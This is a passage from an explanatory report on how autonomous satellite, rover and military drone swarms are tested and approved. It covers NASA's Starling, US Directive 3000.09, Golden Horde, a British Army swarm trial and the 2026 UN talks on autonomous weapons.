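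The arrangement works much like the permits in the corridor, provided that only one operator can accept responsibility for each close approach and the other stays on its predicted path. The service is also somewhat like a central dispatcher, because a shared system on the ground records which operator has agreed to move, although each fleet decides how to do so.

The Starlink test is an advance on ROMEO because a satellite fired its thrusters according to an autonomous plan. NASA first described the event as resolving a close approach with a Starlink satellite, but its 2026 revision calls it a "conjunction simulation test", which suggests that the team staged some or all of the danger. NASA's accounts also omit the distance between the satellites, the length of the warning and the number of attempts, so it is unclear how much the test proves. Before the test, Benz had listed coordinated planning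 and execution of swarm manoeuvres as a remaining gap. The test didn't close that gap, because one satellite moving aside doesn't show that a swarm can rearrange itself.

SpaceX has since opened its screening to others. The company says it ran a closed trial of its traffic-management platform with over a dozen operators, and SmallSat News (2026) reported in August that outside operators could submit their positions and planned manoeuvres for free. Wider use should produce better evidence than a single test, if SpaceX publishes both the failures and the successes.

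### Larger swarms and lunar rovers

The extended mission also gave the observation software control of some hardware. In 2025, according to NASA, a spacecraft that detected a jump in electron density could switch on its radio, alert the others and start planning with them. A wrong decision could now waste power or leave a spacecraft silent, whereas earlier it could only produce a bad list of GPS satellites. The swarm also tested new navigation software that can plan manoeuvres around other objects. SpaceNews' *Making multiple breakthroughs in spacecraft swarms* reported in December 2025 that the extended mission was due to end in December 2026.

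Testing the software on three spacecraft can't establish whether it would work on a hundred. To study this, the team used flight computers on the ground to simulate swarms that provide navigation signals around the Moon. NASA describes racks holding 100 spacecraft computers and nearly 100 tests over two years, with swarms of various sizes in high and low orbits. It doesn't say whether all 100 computers ever ran as one swarm, and it gives no failure rate. Even if 100 representative tests produced no failures, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. The first round ended in September 2024, and NASA planned to begin a second, with larger swarms, in 2026.

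Ground tests like these are good for testing whether the planning software can keep up as the group grows, but worse at showing what happens when messages are lost. Benz notes that the Starling team found it hard to reproduce the radio network in a laboratory, and the spacecraft depended on that network to reach agreement.

NASA's next test of cooperation is the CADRE project, which will send three small rovers to the Moon to decide among themselves how to explore an area. The rovers had not launched when *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves* (Kanjumba, 2026) described the plan on 4 September, so there are no results from the Moon yet. Starling's figures are a poor guide to how safe the rovers will be. Starling could lose at most a measurement from two seconds of disagreement, but two rovers that both decide to drive through the same gap could collide in that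 time.

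## How military swarms are tested and approved

The Starling team could let its observation software run freely because a bad choice wasted only a measurement. An armed swarm that chooses badly can kill people, so governments require officials to review such weapons before anyone uses them. In the United States, the main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

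### What the US directive requires

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" by itself after someone has switched it on. Its design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A commander can do that before launch, by choosing the kind of target, the area and the time, without approving each strike. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision.

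The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also sets requirements for the weapon and its developers:

- Engineers must verify and validate the hardware and software, and test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
- The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator.
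- After changing the software, developers must test it again to show that the safety features still work.
- The technology must be traceable, which means that the people responsible understand it and can audit the methods, data and documents behind it.

Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment unless it is exempt, according to Army Recognition. One exemption covers weapons that defend a base or ship against a sudden mass attack under human supervision. The 2023 revision of the policy added a flowchart and a working group to help with these decisions, but no major new limits, Breaking Defense reports. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it couldn't comment on the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders can't tell whether a swarm has ever passed a review or what evidence the reviewers accepted.

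### Changes since 2023

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. No revised text appears to have become public by December, although the Pentagon could have issued one without publishing it. In April it approved a new doctrine on choosing targets without publishing it, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine envisions AI starting actions that people now start themselves, while people monitor it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously.

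DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes a letter from Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, who doubts that 90 days is enough to analyse the risks. Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting US troops. He also warned that an enemy might deliberately trigger an accident so that a host country would close its bases to US forces. Such an enemy would look for conditions the testers had missed.

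New Pentagon software rules took effect on 8 September. They require people to review any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, and developers to record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* adds that teams must plan tests early and connect operational evaluation to the software delivery process. The development records would help an auditor establish how a drone's software was written, but the auditor would also need a record of the messages each drone received in flight to reconstruct an incident.

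The Pentagon is also reorganising its testing. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists one joint task force as responsible for operational testing, training and deployment of autonomous systems. A task force that has to deploy weapons quickly has a reason to accept weak test results, so outside reviewers should see the data too.

British policy doesn't require a person to approve every attack either. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This can mean live supervision or limits people set beforehand, depending on the situation. In 2024 the ministry issued JSP 936, a directive on making military AI dependable.

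### One weapon or a group

The US directive applies to a "weapon system", a term broad enough to cover one drone or a whole swarm, but it has no separate procedure for groups. It requires testers to look for unexpected emergent behaviour, but it describes the cause as complex surroundings affecting a weapon, not weapons affecting each other. The British policy and the new US software rules also cover systems in general and have no special test for group behaviour.

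CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials still take the definition to mean the drone or munition, and so overlook the software that directs many of them. It proposes a definition that covers any agent, whether a munition or a program, that can select and engage targets by itself. This would include a central program that assigns targets to a hundred drones.

The definition of an autonomous weapon system might not cover a distributed swarm. Suppose a scout drone can identify targets but carries no weapon, and an armed drone attacks whatever the scout reports. Neither drone both selects and engages targets, so neither meets the definition alone, but together they can find and destroy a target without anyone's approval. Reviewers can avoid this gap by treating the whole swarm as the weapon system.

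Rules for single weapons can also fail to prevent a bad result for the group. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that a person has selected, and the 2012 version of the directive required those on uncrewed vehicles to keep to this limit even if they lost contact. Two drones that have lost contact could both obey this rule and still make the needless double strike described earlier, because an operator had selected the radar.

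Test results for one drone can be misleading too. If each of eight drones stays inside the approved area on 99% of missions, and they fail independently, at least one strays on about 8% of missions. If jamming makes them fail together, that figure could be lower, but all eight armed drones might stray at once.

### Golden Horde

The US Air Force tried to keep a group of weapons predictable by restricting its choices. In the Golden Horde programme, the Air Force Research Laboratory fitted small glide bombs with radios and seekers so they could share information and change targets after release. The bombs could choose only among "plays", cooperative behaviours that people had approved and loaded before the flight. They also had rules of engagement that no play could override, and they didn't use machine learning to decide what to attack.

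Limiting the bombs to a fixed set of approved targets makes the group much easier to check. If four bombs can each choose any of six targets, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 possible assignments, and a computer can quickly test each one against a rule such as "no more than two bombs on one target". The check covers the bombs' choices but not their perception, so a seeker could still mistake a bus for an approved target.

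According to the laboratory, the two bombs in the first flight test, on 15 December 2020, chose their targets but did not fly to them. After an F-16 dropped them, the bombs made contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer. Their rules ranked other targets above the jammer, so they worked together to identify the two with the highest priority. But because of an improper software load, the new target positions never reached the bombs' navigation systems, and both bombs flew to a fail-safe location instead.

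The fault was in the connection between the decision and the steering, so an engineer who had checked only the plays would have missed it. Starling's team likewise found that its software sent commands at the wrong times even after the plans met every limit. To find such faults, testers need to run the complete system, including the exact software that will fly.

A drone can hover when something goes wrong, but a glide bomb has to land somewhere, so planners must choose an acceptable fail-safe location before launch. This fallback worked in December only because the bombs could still navigate. It could also cause harm if people moved into the location after the planners chose it.

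The laboratory reported success with four bombs in February 2021 and six in May, when the bombs also accepted a new target from the ground during flight. These results are good evidence that the fault was fixable and that the bombs could cooperate, but they provide little evidence about reliability. Although the programme dropped 12 bombs across the three tests, it tried group behaviour only three times, and the group failed to reach its chosen targets in one of those trials.

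### The British Army trial

In September 2026, Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, announced that the Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with a swarm of eight uncrewed aircraft. Two industry teams had built competing versions, one led by Applied Intuition and the other by BlueBear, a Saab company. Dstl describes the experiments as the country's first "high technology readiness" demonstrations of a swarm under collective control. The announcement focuses on jobs such as surveillance and reconnaissance and doesn't mention weapons.

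| What Dstl announced | What it released as evidence |
|---|---|
| The Army experimented successfully in a realistic military environment | Eight aircraft and eight weeks, but no number of flights |
| The trials let the Army judge whether the swarms could do representative battlefield tasks | No completion rates |
| The Army needs to know how to use swarms safely | No counts of collisions, lost links or human interventions |
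| The technology could also suit ground vehicles and boats | No results for either |

Dstl released no safety or reliability data. Even a perfect record would have been limited evidence. If the swarm had flown 40 times without a failure, once every weekday for eight weeks, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 7%. The Army may have much better data than it has published. Janes, a defence publication, reports that Applied Intuition flew an eight-vehicle test on 28 April, but the company declined to give further details of its contract because of ministry restrictions.

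Official descriptions of the project also differ. An MP asked what the government had done to deliver land drone swarms. Forces News quotes the armed forces minister's reply that the first phase had developed a software test bed, now in use for experiments. Dstl's test bed, however, consists of aircraft. Its software may transfer to ground vehicles, but these must deal with ditches, trees and people at close range, so the developers would have to repeat most of the tests.

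The government has already made plans that depend on such systems. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* notes that the plan promises AI-enabled swarms, and argues that people often discuss swarming with little understanding of what is possible today. Publishing flight counts and failure rates would improve that understanding, and the ministry could probably do so without revealing tactics.

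### Whether limits make a swarm predictable

The case for approving swarms is that a commander doesn't have to predict every turn a drone will make, as long as everything the swarm could do within its permitted tasks, area and time is acceptable. Run-time filters can enforce many of these limits.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). In its 2021 position, the ICRC counted a weapon as unpredictable if people couldn't sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects. The concern is partly legal, because a commander can't apply the rules that protect civilians without some idea of what the weapon will hit. Anews' *Why is the world struggling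 to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where.

The two sides partly agree, because the ICRC also recommends limits on the area, duration and scale of an attack. They disagree about whether a weapon that stays within such limits can still be too unpredictable to use.

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes ten autonomous drones that attacked a field near Bakhmut in Ukraine two years earlier and killed at least two combatants. The drones' maker said that "everything will be dead" in the selected area. That effect is very predictable, but such an attack is lawful only if somebody has made sure that no civilians are in the area and that none will arrive before the attack ends.

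In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* cites a *New York Times* investigation which found that operators had directed the drone towards the station, where its software appeared to select propane tanks as the target. The attack involved one drone, not a swarm. Limiting the area did not protect the civilians because the operators had chosen the wrong area to attack.

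Designers can make cooperation between drones more predictable. For example, they can give the swarm one strike permit per target, so that two drones can't both attack the same radar. If the permit is lost, no drone attacks the radar, which is usually the safer mistake. But no rule for coordinating the drones can determine who will be near the radar in ten minutes. A swarm that searches a large area for an hour therefore needs much stronger evidence for approval than one that attacks an isolated ship within a minute.

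*Swarm Robotics* (2020), a study from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) by Merel Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli, discusses how people can control a swarm when they can't direct each robot separately. They then control it partly through their choice of task, limits and coordination method, so a reviewer should examine all three. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, has since warned that AI is shortening the time between identifying and striking a target (*AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in warfare*, a UN News report reposted by kolaking). If that time becomes too short for a person to object, people can control the swarm only through the limits set before launch.

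### The 2026 UN talks

Governments negotiate rules for these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of possible new rules. Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, relaying the *Washington Post*, says they agreed only after the US and Russian delegations had spent about 15 hours on the last day cutting safeguards from the draft. The delegations removed requirements for systems to operate "predictably" and "reliably", and for a person to verify targets identified by AI before a strike. The account comes from three people familiar with the closed meetings.

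Three months earlier, NSPM-11 had required AI for US national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. These positions don't necessarily conflict, because a government can want reliable weapons and still refuse to let other countries judge whether its weapons are reliable. But removing the words left governments with one less reason to agree on how to measure reliability.

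The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. As a compromise, the countries agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument, but did not decide whether it will be binding.

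The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because the experts now have a mandate to develop an instrument, but no country has accepted a new obligation to test a swarm or prove that it is predictable.

### Questions that trials could answer

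Some of the disagreement is about facts, and militaries could collect the evidence with aircraft that carry no live weapons:

| Question | What testers could measure |
|---|---|
| Do the limits hold under attack? | How often any drone leaves the area or continues past the deadline while testers jam radios and send false GPS signals |
| Can commanders predict the effects? | How often the swarm's simulated strikes fall outside what commanders wrote down beforehand |
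| Can a person stop the swarm? | The time from the order until the last drone obeys |
| Does size matter? | How these results change from two drones to eight or twenty |
| How long does an area stay clear? | The time until a civilian enters an area that observers had found empty |

The directive requires a weapon to stop if it can't complete its attack within the intended limits, but stopping a swarm by radio may be hard. The radios that Phillips and colleagues flew lost 40% of their messages. With similar radios, one stop order would reach all eight drones less than 2% of the time. Five attempts would reach all eight 92% of the time if the losses were independent, but a jammer could block every attempt. It would be safer to give each drone a permission to attack that expires unless the commander renews it, because a jammer that blocked the renewals would then end the attack.

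The prediction test addresses the ICRC's objection most directly. It should include commanders who didn't help to design the swarm, and testers who are free to introduce unexpected conditions. The commanders' predictions should be specific, because "something in this square will be hit" would nearly always be right. If the predictions failed on 1% of missions, supporters could argue that commanders already accept similar uncertainty with other weapons, but a 20% failure rate would make it hard to claim that the limits were enough.

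Governments would still have to decide what failure rate to accept, and for some opponents no rate would be low enough when the targets are people. Cordula Droege, the ICRC's director for international law, doesn't want to ban all autonomous weapons, but Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026) quotes her as saying that letting machines target human beings can be seen as a moral line that nobody may cross. On that view, a swarm that targeted people would be unacceptable even if it always did exactly what its commander predicted.
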